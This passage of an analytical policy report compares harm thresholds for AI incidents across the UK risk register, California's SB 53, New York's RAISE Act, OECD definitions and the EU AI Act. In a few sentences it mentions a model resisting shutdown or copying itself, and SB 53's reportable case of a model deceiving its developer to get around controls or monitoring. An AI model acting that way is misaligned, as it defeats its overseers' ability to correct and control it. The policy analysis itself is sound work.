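One of the new entries in 2026, "digital resilience failure", may partly fill this gap. It builds on lessons from July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The cause was an ordinary mistake in software that many organisations used, rather than an attack.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the scenario could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control, banking and broadcasting, and cause widespread failures of smartphones and other smart devices. Its likelihood could be from 1% to over 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. The central score appears to be 4 for both, which means a 5–25% chance and a significant impact.

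On the 2023 scale, that range runs from a moderate event, which might kill 41 people, to a catastrophic one, which has no upper limit. Officials gave definite ratings to the new scenarios for cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, with a moderate impact and a 5–25% chance. The accident might be worse than the attacks because each attack strikes one kind of target, while a fault in shared software can strike hospitals, banks and airports at the same time. Insurers worry about the same kind of accumulation.

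An AI system that accidentally disabled widely used software would have many of the same consequences as a faulty software update. Officials call the register "cause-agnostic", meaning that they plan for consequences that different risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of communications, whatever the cause. An ambulance service that can work without its computers for three days is better prepared whether a faulty update or an AI system disables them.

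A generic plan for a digital outage is less useful for ending the emergency than for surviving it. After a faulty update, engineers can withdraw it and repair the affected machines, and the update does nothing new in the meantime. If an AI system were still acting, responders would first have to find it and stop it, perhaps with help from a company in another country. The plan might not specify who should call that company or who has the authority to order it to act.

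### The open-ended top level

Any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths reaches level 5, the top level for deaths, no matter how many more people die. Suppose that half of Britain's roughly 69 million people fell ill in a pandemic and that 1% of those who fell ill died (an invented rate). About 345,000 people would die. If the scale continued to rise fivefold at each level, this pandemic would score 8.

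The missing levels could mislead anyone who uses the matrix to set priorities. Consider two scenarios:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths if it happens | 2,000 | 345,000 |
| Chance in five years | 10% | 2% |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 3 |
| Deaths × chance | 200 | 6,900 |

The expected death toll from Scenario B is more than 34 times as high as that from Scenario A. Scenario A still looks worse on the matrix, because it has the same impact score and a higher likelihood.

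The cap at 5 is defensible if officials read a scenario's full description before they spend any money, because a score of 5 already marks the scenario as needing serious attention. A ninth or tenth level would also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. But a matrix is meant to let busy people compare 95 entries without reading the descriptions. Adding one or two levels at the top, or printing the estimated deaths beside each catastrophic entry, would take very little work.

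### Discarded extremes

The reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely variations, which can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. In 90 cases out of 100 it kills five people, in nine cases it kills 500, and in one case it kills 100,000. The average is about 1,050 deaths per escape, and 1,000 of those come from the worst case. If officials consider that case too unlikely and plan for 500 deaths, they leave out the case that accounts for about 95% of the expected deaths.

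Officials argue that planning has to be proportionate. A country that prepared fully for the worst version of every risk would have little money left for anything else, and much of the equipment would deteriorate in storage. Officials also argue that the same stockpiles and response teams help in many different emergencies, including ones nobody foresaw.

That argument is fairly persuasive when the extreme case is a larger version of the planned one, since hospitals that have prepared for 500 patients will save some people when 5,000 arrive. It is weaker when the extreme case differs in kind. Before Covid-19, the British pandemic scenario described an illness like influenza, and officials assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for other respiratory diseases. After Covid-19 they replaced the scenario with a more general one that covers a wider range of pathogens,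 and they added measures such as the government's own ability to deliver services. These changes suggest that the old scenario was too narrow as well as too small.

The same question would arise with AI. Officials who based a scenario on past incidents would presumably plan for a somewhat larger software outage, and they might decide that a model copying itself or resisting being switched off was too unlikely to include. They might be right, but with so few records, the line between a reasonable worst case and a discarded one would depend mostly on whom they consulted.

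### Short periods and weak estimates

A five-year period makes the risk of rare events look small. A disaster with a 0.2% chance of happening each year has about a 1% chance of happening within five years and a 9.5% chance within 50. A new flood barrier or power station will probably last 50 years, so the 50-year chance is the relevant one when deciding how strong to make it.

The UK government has partly answered this criticism. In the 2023 edition, it said it had lengthened the period for non-malicious risks to five years after its largest review of the assessment so far. The review drew on a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning and included scrutiny by the Royal Academy of Engineering.

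If every risk's yearly chance stays constant, using a longer period doesn't change how the risks are ranked by likelihood. A risk that is more likely than another over five years is also more likely over 50. The choice of period matters most when some yearly chances are rising or when officials use different periods for different risks, and both problems apply to AI.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has criticised the emphasis on likelihood. It proposed that officials also assess the country's vulnerability to each acute risk, considering existing protections and how well they work, response plans, and how quickly the event would develop.

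For example, power cuts in two regions might both have a 3% chance over five years and an impact score of 4. In one region, every hospital has tested its generators and has fuel for a week, while in the other, half the generators haven't been started for years. If officials had scored the impact carefully, the scores should already reflect this difference, but nobody could tell from a single number that the generators were the problem.

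Assessing vulnerability is useful for AI risks mainly because it doesn't require a good estimate of likelihood. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of a serious AI accident in the next five years is 1% or 20%. It is much easier to find out how many hospitals rely on the same software supplier, whether their staff can work with paper records for three days, and how long it would take to disconnect a faulty system.

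## Death and dollar thresholds in American AI statutes

British officials grade emergencies on a scale, but California's SB 53 sets a single threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Legislature's records show how most of the bill's wording developed from draft to draft, and often why it changed, but the reasons for the two numbers are much harder to find.

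### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, tried to pass a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, gives the best short account of the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harms", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. They would also have needed outside auditors and a way to shut the whole system down.

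A dispute over what counted as a critical harm could therefore have kept a product off the market. Under SB 53, a large developer that finds a catastrophic risk must report on it and follow its own published framework, but the Act doesn't prohibit the release.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost even when companies used them for harmless tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". In the long passage of his veto message that committee staff reproduced, he didn't say how large a catastrophe he meant.

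California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for a report, which was published in June 2025. The report advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. Committee staff used this advice to justify SB 53's list of dangerous things a model might do. The advice doesn't help legislators set death or dollar thresholds, since a search engine could also contribute to 50 deaths, or to 5,000.

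### From 100 people to 50

Staff wrote a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* (2025). By then the bill had nearly reached its final form. The main differences are:

| | Bill heard in July | Bill as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killed or seriously injured | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Money | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
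| Event wording | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Where incident reports go | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | Not yet specified | $1 million per violation |

In July, the committee lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 50, as part of a package of amendments that Wiener accepted. Staff explained most of the package at length. For example, they added a minimum revenue of $100 million to spare small companies, and annual audits because companies shouldn't assess themselves. But they gave no reason for halving the number of victims. This substantive change appears only in the marked-up text of the bill, which they introduced with a remark about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments".

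The committee's July analysis contains one argument about the level of harm. Staff wrote that the "high threshold" meant that "only the most dire situations are captured". This is a reason for a high number, and it supports 100 better than 50. The sentence does not appear in the September analysis.

The July amendments would also have used the definition to set fines. A company that knowingly broke the law would have faced a penalty of up to $100,000 if nobody was in danger. If the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, the maximum would have been $1 million, rising to $10 million for a repeat violation. Legislators later replaced these tiers with fines of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation.

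Some summaries misstate the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Committee staff summarised the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", which leaves out serious injuries. *SB 53*, an explanation by Jon Iwry of Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, gives it as "50 or more people", but the Act requires more than 50. Iwry also lists the dangerous behaviours as alternatives to the casualty and money thresholds, whereas the Act requires both one of the behaviours and harm above a threshold. On his reading, any model that might evade its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk, however minor the worst result.

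### Fewer causes

Legislators lowered the casualty threshold but narrowed the rest of the definition. The July bill covered any model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted version covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Three invented cases show how much this changed:

| Foreseeable event | Bill heard in July | Bill as enacted |
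| --- | --- | --- |
| A gang uses a model to write ransomware, which does $3 billion in damage | Counts | Probably doesn't count, because people directed the attack |
| An unsupervised model steals $20 million from each of 60 banks over two months | Counts, as a scheme or course of conduct | Unclear |
| A model gives expert help to someone who releases a pathogen, and 70 people fall gravely ill | Doesn't count | Counts |

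The ransomware case is probably the most important of these. Criminals already use software to attack companies, so an attack by people with a model's help is easier to foresee than an attack by a model alone. Removing such assisted attacks from the definition may have narrowed the law more than halving the required number of victims widened it.

Trade groups had asked for changes of this sort. In a letter that staff reproduced in July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that plenty of ordinary software can help with a cyberattack. They also said that listing a "single incident" together with a "scheme or course of conduct" was contradictory and vastly expanded the bill. The two weren't really contradictory, since a law can cover both, but the final text doesn't include the broader wording.

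### Reporting a critical safety incident

The definition of catastrophic risk also feeds into SB 53's reporting duty. Every frontier developer, not only a large one, must report a "critical safety incident". The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
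- Harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a developer loses control of a model, the incident counts even if only one person is injured, and a case of deception counts even if no one is harmed. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion therefore matter less here than in the definition of catastrophic risk, although they still affect what counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk".

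The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

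Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on 1 June that it has lost control of a model running a factory's machines, that a worker has a broken arm, and that the machines are still moving. The developer has to alert an authority by 9 a.m. on 2 June and report to the emergency office by 16 June.

Fifteen days is very little time to estimate a large financial loss, though it is ample for confirming an injury such as a broken arm. PCS staff needed four months to settle their estimate for Hurricane Irene. A developer could easily reach the deadline without knowing whether a cyberattack caused $600 million or $1.6 billion in damage. The Act also doesn't specify whether the 15 days start when the company discovers the attack or when it discovers that the attack qualifies. Trade groups complained that companies may not know all the facts in time. The Act partly addresses this by allowing a developer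 to file an amended report later.

The 24-hour rule has a bigger gap, and may not cover the example that committee staff used to explain it. Their September analysis describes a developer that detects that its model "helped develop a bioweapon". If nobody has released the weapon, the case doesn't seem to fit any of the four kinds of incident. There is no harm yet, the developer still controls the model, nobody has stolen the weights, and the model hasn't deceived anyone.

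The July version was better suited to early warnings because it covered any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property. The committee's amendments added a duty to report the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. All of these provisions were later removed. If spies copy the weights of the world's most capable model and wait a year to use them, the developer probably has nothing to report until somebody is injured. In September, staff still described the system as a way to deal with harms "before escalating into catastrophes".

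### An emergency office with another definition

In July the committee asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. By September the bill sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which prepares for disasters. Staff didn't explain the choice directly, but the committee's question suggests that response speed was a reason. The Assembly's floor analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the office's work under the bill might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, plus the cost of setting up the reporting system.

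California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already worked with a definition of emergency that has no numerical threshold. The state's Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency in "conditions of disaster or extreme peril to the safety of persons and property". In 2025, legislators passed a bill to add landslides to the Act's list of examples. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 1 October, two days after he signed SB 53. In his veto message, reprinted in Cal OES's *End of Year Legislative Report 2025* (2025), he argued that the general wording already covered landslides and that adding them could suggest that anything missing from the list was ineligible.

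In the same week, the governor approved a closed list of AI dangers with exact thresholds and rejected a slightly longer list of natural ones. The decisions are consistent because he wants as much freedom as possible to respond to a disaster, while a company that faces a fine needs to know fairly precisely what the law covers. SB 53's thresholds therefore probably wouldn't limit the state's response. If an AI system caused a disaster that killed 12 people, the governor could presumably still proclaim an emergency.

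### New York, Illinois and Congress

By July 2025, both houses of New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and it was awaiting a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul. Californian committee staff wrote that the two states' bills defined the relevant risks and incidents similarly. The duties and penalties were quite different:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 as enacted |
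| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, plus a 24-hour alert if danger is imminent |
| Outside audits | Required | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of computing power for training | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, repeat violation | 30% of that cost | $30 million | $1 million |

The deadline for SB 1047 comes from Wharton, and the rest comes from the committee's analyses. For a model whose computing power cost $100 million, SB 1047's penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts as in the New York bill. Committee staff don't mention the match. It could be a coincidence, or New York's drafters may have turned California's percentages into fixed amounts.

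There is better evidence that New York influenced California. In July, staff pointed out that New York's deadline was 72 hours while SB 53 allowed 15 days, and proposed the 24-hour rule in response. Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois, but the influence can't have run only in that direction, since New York's legislators passed their bill before California settled on its 50-person threshold. Singer and colleagues are also describing the frameworks as a whole, so their claim doesn't prove that New York or Illinois copied California's thresholds.

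Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal law or guidance document if its standards for reporting incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that follows the approved federal standards then also complies with California's reporting rules. The office couldn't approve a federal law that required reports only of incidents that killed at least 500 people, because that standard would be far weaker than California's. This procedure doesn't change the Act's own thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

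### The thresholds on older scales

The smallest events that could meet SB 53's thresholds can be compared with the older definitions. The table assumes that all other requirements are met, and treats $1 billion as the amount of damage:

| | 51 deaths | 51 serious injuries, no deaths | $1 billion in property damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK risk register | Level 3 of 5 | Level 2 of 5 | Level 3 of 5, near the top |
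| EM-DAT | Over five times the minimum of 10 | Below the minimum of 100 affected | No monetary minimum |
| Swiss Re | Over twice the minimum of 20 | Just above the minimum of 50 | About seven times the minimum economic loss |
| PCS | No minimum for deaths | No minimum for injuries | 40 times the minimum, if fully insured |

On the British scale, $1 billion is in level 3 as long as a pound is worth more than a dollar, because level 4 starts at £1 billion. At $1.30 to the pound, $1 billion is about £770 million.

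These British ratings are for single indicators, not overall scores. By these ratings, California's threshold for "catastrophic" is "moderate", or "limited" if no one dies.

The row for injuries is the most surprising. If a model's unsupervised conduct seriously injured 51 people in California and nobody declared an emergency or called for international help, the event would pass SB 53's casualty threshold but be too small for EM-DAT. That is odd for a legal definition of catastrophe, since EM-DAT's threshold is deliberately low and lets in bus crashes. It is less odd if "serious injury" means something like a lost limb, because the 100 affected people EM-DAT requires can include those who only needed temporary shelter.

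The thresholds also imply an exchange rate between people and money. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, up from $10 million in the July bill. The equivalent at the bottom of Britain's level 3 is about £2.4 million per death, so for a given number of victims, SB 53 requires far more property damage than the British scale does. Nothing in the committee's analyses suggests that anyone intended this, and the committee doubled the rate by changing one number and leaving the other alone.

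### Where the numbers may have come from

None of the three Assembly analyses gives insurance or disaster practice as a reason for the thresholds, nor does Wiener's statement or the letter from the bill's supporters. Assembly staff did draw lessons from other industries on other subjects. They cited tobacco companies to show why firms should disclose their research, and energy companies' predictions of climate damage to argue for outside audits. For incident reporting, they quoted the experts' comparison with systems that collect reports of medical complications and faulty equipment.

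Staff traced the $100 million revenue minimum to a proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. They noted that the limit of 10²⁶ operations matched SB 1047 and was ten times the European Union's. Because staff gave sources for these numbers, the lack of one for 100, 50 or $1 billion suggests that those figures had no very specific source.

The figures are unlikely to come from AI developers' own safety thresholds. Staff quoted two of these in July. Google's threshold was whether a model could cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more, and OpenAI's was whether a model could meaningfully help novices make known biological threats. Both measure a model's capabilities rather than the number of victims. These thresholds probably explain why SB 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for capabilities. In its letter supporting the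 bill, Anthropic described a catastrophic risk as one of "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", but gave no figure for either.

Iwry explains SB 53 as a set of concessions to industry after the failure of SB 1047. This fits most of the later changes. In the September analysis, staff listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including removing the audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But lowering the number of victims broadened the definition, so it can't have been a concession to industry. The committee that lowered it was also making the bill stricter in several other ways, which is probably the best clue to its purpose. Industry groups then won those 13 changes while the number stayed at 50, perhaps because they didn't think it was worth fighting over.

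Habit is the most plausible explanation for the $1 billion threshold. The figure is round and sounds very large, and staff wrote that the bill drew on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the experts' report. Nothing in the analyses links the figure to the American list of billion-dollar weather disasters.

### What the drafters left out

The experts had advised legislators to provide ways to update numerical thresholds, and even to replace the metrics they use. Their advice was about the thresholds that determine which models and companies to regulate, and the drafters applied it only to those. The July bill let the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer, and the final Act provides for a yearly review of who it covers. The harm thresholds have no provision for review or inflation adjustment.

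The definition also does not account for a community's capacity to cope. If an unsupervised model attacked the only hospital in a remote county of 15,000 people and 30 patients died, the county would surely need outside help, but the attack would be below the threshold. A similar attack that killed 51 patients in a city of 4 million would be above it.

This omission is fairly reasonable, because a company deciding whether to release a model can't know which county an attack will hit and would struggle to apply a test that depended on the number of local hospital beds. The drafters could more easily have added a threshold for disruption, such as a million people without water or phone service for three days.

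Neither version gives a figure for likelihood. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained in July that the definition "lacks clear and objective thresholds". This criticism was unfair regarding casualties and dollar losses, which have numerical thresholds, but reasonable regarding the chance of harm. The drafters changed the casualty threshold, the causes, the event wording and where reports are sent, but left "foreseeable and material" unchanged.

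The word "material" probably matters more than whether the threshold is 100 or 50 victims. Suppose a developer estimates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that its model will help someone kill or seriously injure more than 100 people with a pathogen. The chance of more than 50 victims might be 1.1 in 10,000, only a tenth higher, because a pathogen that can infect 50 people can usually infect 100. Whether the company has to treat the risk as catastrophic therefore depends almost entirely on whether it considers a chance of about 1 in 10,000 "material".

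## How OECD, European and Chinese texts grade AI harm

California's legislative analyses give no source for the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, names the sources of its definition of an "AI disaster". In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) use the term for a serious AI incident that stops a community or society from working normally and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" without outside help. They write that they based this on the disaster definitions of UNDRR and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies.

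So at least one AI definition does come from disaster management. But the OECD made capacity to cope part of its definition, while the UN text mentions it only in a note. If an AI failure seriously disrupted a large city but the city handled it comfortably, the UN definition would cover the event and the OECD's arguably wouldn't. However, the OECD's phrase "may test" is weak and, read generously, could apply to almost any serious disruption.

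### From hazard to disaster

The OECD's experts and government delegates deliberated for over 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the organisation's website. They began by reviewing more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, most of them from other fields.

*Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) compares many of these definitions, which differ a great deal. Under American aviation rules, one death or serious injury on a flight is enough for an "accident". The international scale for nuclear events has seven levels and uses the word "accident" only from level 4 up. A taxonomy of AI harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has five levels. The top two differ partly in whether a "small number" of people or "many" died, and the taxonomy gives no figure for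 either term.

According to the stocktaking, severity terms without numbers risk being vague and subjective, but choosing numerical thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, and thresholds in dollars may need adjusting from country to country.

The OECD chose words. Its five terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
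| Incident | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of rights |
| Serious incident | A death, or a serious form of one of those harms; disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible |
| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |

An earlier version had a separate level for near misses. The experts dropped it because they found it hard to say objectively when a hazard had come close to causing harm, so a near miss now counts as a hazard.

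One death is enough for a serious incident, and further deaths make no direct difference to the grade. If a faulty update to driver-assistance software killed 300 people across a continent, one or two in each town, every town could cope with its own crash. This would probably still be only a serious incident, the same as a single death. On the British risk register, 300 deaths within the country would reach the second-highest level. A test of capacity to cope works well for harm in one place, but it can miss harm spread thinly over many places.

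### When small incidents add up

The OECD's definitions cover an "event, circumstance or series of events". Perset and Aranda say they chose this wording because smaller AI incidents could together amount to a serious one. SB 53 instead refers to a "single incident".

If software wrongly stops welfare payments to 40 households a month in one city, the first month might be an ordinary incident. After two years, 960 households would have lost income, and the errors together could reasonably count as serious harm to a community.

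The end of the series is less clear. The welfare office might have retrained the software after a year, or a second city might have bought the same product. Under the OECD's wording, a series can involve "one or more AI systems", so it could include both cities and both versions. But the OECD definition has no rule for which events belong together. Insurers use an hours clause to decide this, and PCS groups cyber catastrophes by shared cause or method. The OECD could probably have adopted PCS's approach easily.

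### What happened to "AI disaster"

The term reappeared in March 2025 in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, where Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out what a report of an AI incident should contain. They reviewed four existing resources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and found 88 possible items of information. They kept 29 and made seven of them mandatory.

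Severity is one of the seven mandatory criteria. The person reporting chooses from "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident", "disaster" and "other". The numbers of deaths and injuries and the size of economic losses are optional, so someone could report a disaster without estimating how many people it hurt. The framework gives full definitions of an incident and a hazard, but for a disaster it only cites the earlier work, so people filling in the form have to look up the definition.

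The OECD seemed to be moving towards grading harm by numbers in 2023, when its stocktaking suggested "defining appropriate thresholds" between levels of severity as a possible next step. The 2024 paper left the assessment of seriousness for further discussion, and the 2025 framework included "disaster" on the form without a threshold. Member countries may have been unable to agree on one. The OECD also wanted each jurisdiction to decide which incidents to cover, and a fixed number of deaths would have made that harder.

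The OECD's catalogue lists its *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as non-binding. Neither SB 53 nor the definition of a serious incident in the EU's AI Act uses the term "AI disaster", so calling an event an AI disaster triggers no duty under either law.

### The European "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act makes companies report a "serious incident", an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

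- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

There is no minimum number of victims. The closest numerical threshold is in a related term, "widespread infringement", which requires harm in at least two or three member states, depending on the circumstances.

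Article 73 places the main reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment or policing, and safety components of products that the EU already regulates. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague and that industry has widely criticised this.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats harm to health as serious if, for example, the person needs to go to hospital or stay there longer. For property, seriousness depends mainly on whether the owner can still use it for its intended purpose. The amount of damage isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. That threshold is €15 for a €300 phone and €50 million for a €1 billion power station.

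Read literally, this means an AI system that ruins one phone has caused serious harm to property. According to a footnote, however, assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale and monetary value of the harm. The final version should state which prevails.

The guidance is more restrictive about infrastructure, where a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. It can count as serious merely because it disrupts social and economic activities. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct and the destruction of a power substation that would take years to replace. If a high-risk AI system caused an outage like the one from CrowdStrike's faulty update, the disruption would surely be serious. But it would probably not count, however widespread it was, because engineers can reverse that kind of failure.

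The OECD's list would cover such an outage better because its final category includes serious harm to "communities", while the final category in the European list is limited to property and the environment.

### Borrowing and resemblance

The European definition has several relatives, and the evidence for borrowing varies:

| AI term | Older or parallel text | Evidence of a link |
| --- | --- | --- |
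| Critical infrastructure | Critical Entities Resilience Directive | The AI Act refers to the Directive's definition |
| Examples of serious harm to health | EU guidance on reporting problems with medical devices | The draft guidance says that it was "inspired" by them |
| List of harms that begins with a death | Medical Device Regulation | Resemblance |
| OECD's "serious AI incident" | Proposed AI Act | The OECD says that the two definitions align |

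The 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers incidents that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, used almost the same words, including "might have led or might lead". The similarity is probably not a coincidence, but it doesn't prove where the drafters got the phrase.

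The final AI Act covers only an incident that "leads to" harm, so near misses are no longer included. This is odd for a reporting system that the Commission describes as an early warning. Suppose a model for reading scans misses 30 tumours in a week and a radiologist catches every one. A report of these near misses could help the provider's next customer, whose radiologist may be less careful.

The OECD based its definition of a serious incident on the EU's draft AI Act, and the European Commission now seeks to align its reporting rules with the OECD's framework.

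### Systemic risk

The AI Act uses a different concept, "systemic risk", for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. It means a risk specific to these models that could significantly affect the EU market, either because many people use them or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act's introductory text gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples, but the Act again sets no minimum number of victims.

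In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that trouble at one institution will spread until the financial system stops working. If a bank fails while owing €2 billion to each of five others, some of those may fail too, leaving businesses that never dealt with the first bank unable to get loans.

Both ideas concern harm beyond a single company and its customers. In both fields, regulators also impose duties in advance, partly because many others depend on the company or model. But the mechanism can be quite different. A flaw in a widely used model doesn't need to spread from firm to firm, because every firm that uses the model has the flaw from the start. This risk is closer to the insurer's 10,000 houses on one flood plain than to a chain of failing banks.

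The Act's definition doesn't refer to financial law, so this resemblance is not a documented borrowing. The OECD's stocktaking cites the Basel Framework for banks, but as an example of how to grade financial losses.

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the template's fields follow Commitment 9 of the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act.

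A model comes under these rules because it could harm society as a whole, but its provider must then report incidents that may involve only a single death. This lower threshold for reporting is fairly sensible, because the first death may be the earliest sign of a flaw that affects everyone who uses the model.

### Numerical grades in China

China grades industrial accidents and cybersecurity incidents using numerical thresholds for harm. With several grades, a small miscount can matter less than it does with a single threshold. Under SB 53, one death can decide whether an incident reaches the casualty threshold. On a hypothetical scale with grades that start at 1, 5, 25 and 125 deaths, a miscount of one death would move an accident by one grade at most, and usually not at all. A government can also attach different consequences to each grade, such as having local officials investigate small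 accidents and national officials investigate large ones.

Somebody still has to choose where each grade begins, so the OECD's worry about arbitrary thresholds applies several times over.

It is not yet clear whether any Chinese AI rule refers to these grades. Even a rule with a similar scale might not refer to them, since many governments grade emergencies and their scales tend to look alike.

### Three deaths in a hospital

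Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. One night, after a faulty update, the system ranks patients with sepsis too low. The doctors follow the ranking, and three patients die before the morning staff notice the error and switch to paper. The records are intact, and the system is working again two days later.

Losing the hospital's system for two days is plainly a serious incident under the OECD's definitions. It isn't a disaster if nearby hospitals can take patients in the meantime, but it might be on an island with only one hospital, because the outage could test the island's capacity to cope. Neither label imposes any obligations.

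Under the European rules, the answer depends on what kind of product the system is. The Commission's draft counts indirect causes, and gives the example of a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition. The doctors' involvement therefore wouldn't take the case outside the definition. But software that ranks patients for treatment may well be a medical device. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, so the deaths would be reported under the medical-device rules instead.

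Those rules are stricter than the AI Act's own definition in one respect, because they also cover incidents that "might have led" to a death. The incident would still count under them if a nurse had spotted the error and all three patients had recovered.

If the system is high-risk but not a medical device, the provider must report the deaths under the AI Act within ten days of becoming aware of the incident. A provider that learned of them on 3 March would have until 13 March. If the failure had also permanently destroyed patient records, the deadline for a serious and irreversible disruption would be two days, or 5 March. The provider can send an incomplete report first if it doesn't yet know whether the records are recoverable.

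The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This could be awkward for a software company, because its engineers will want to replace the faulty update at once, but the update is also the main evidence.

If an AI system that manages hospital supplies lets the oxygen run out and three patients die, the provider may still have nothing to report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, because stock control doesn't obviously belong to any of the Act's high-risk uses.

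| Text | Does it cover the three deaths? | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD definitions | Yes, as a serious incident | A voluntary report, if anyone makes one |
| AI Act, medical device | Only if fundamental-rights obligations were infringed | The deaths go through the medical-device rules |
| AI Act, other high-risk system | Yes | A report within ten days and an investigation |
| AI Act, system that isn't high-risk | Not under Article 73 | No report under that article |
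| SB 53 | Far below the casualty threshold | Probably nothing, unless a frontier developer had lost control of its model |

In China, the failure's grade would depend first on whether officials treated it as an industrial accident, a cybersecurity incident or something else, such as a medical matter.

Hospitals may also have their own reporting duties. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires critical entities to report significant disruptions within 24 hours. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty, the AI Act requires additional reports only about fundamental rights.

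The duties in Article 73 don't apply yet. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* (2025), which announced the draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. In August 2026 the bank still described the guidance as a draft.

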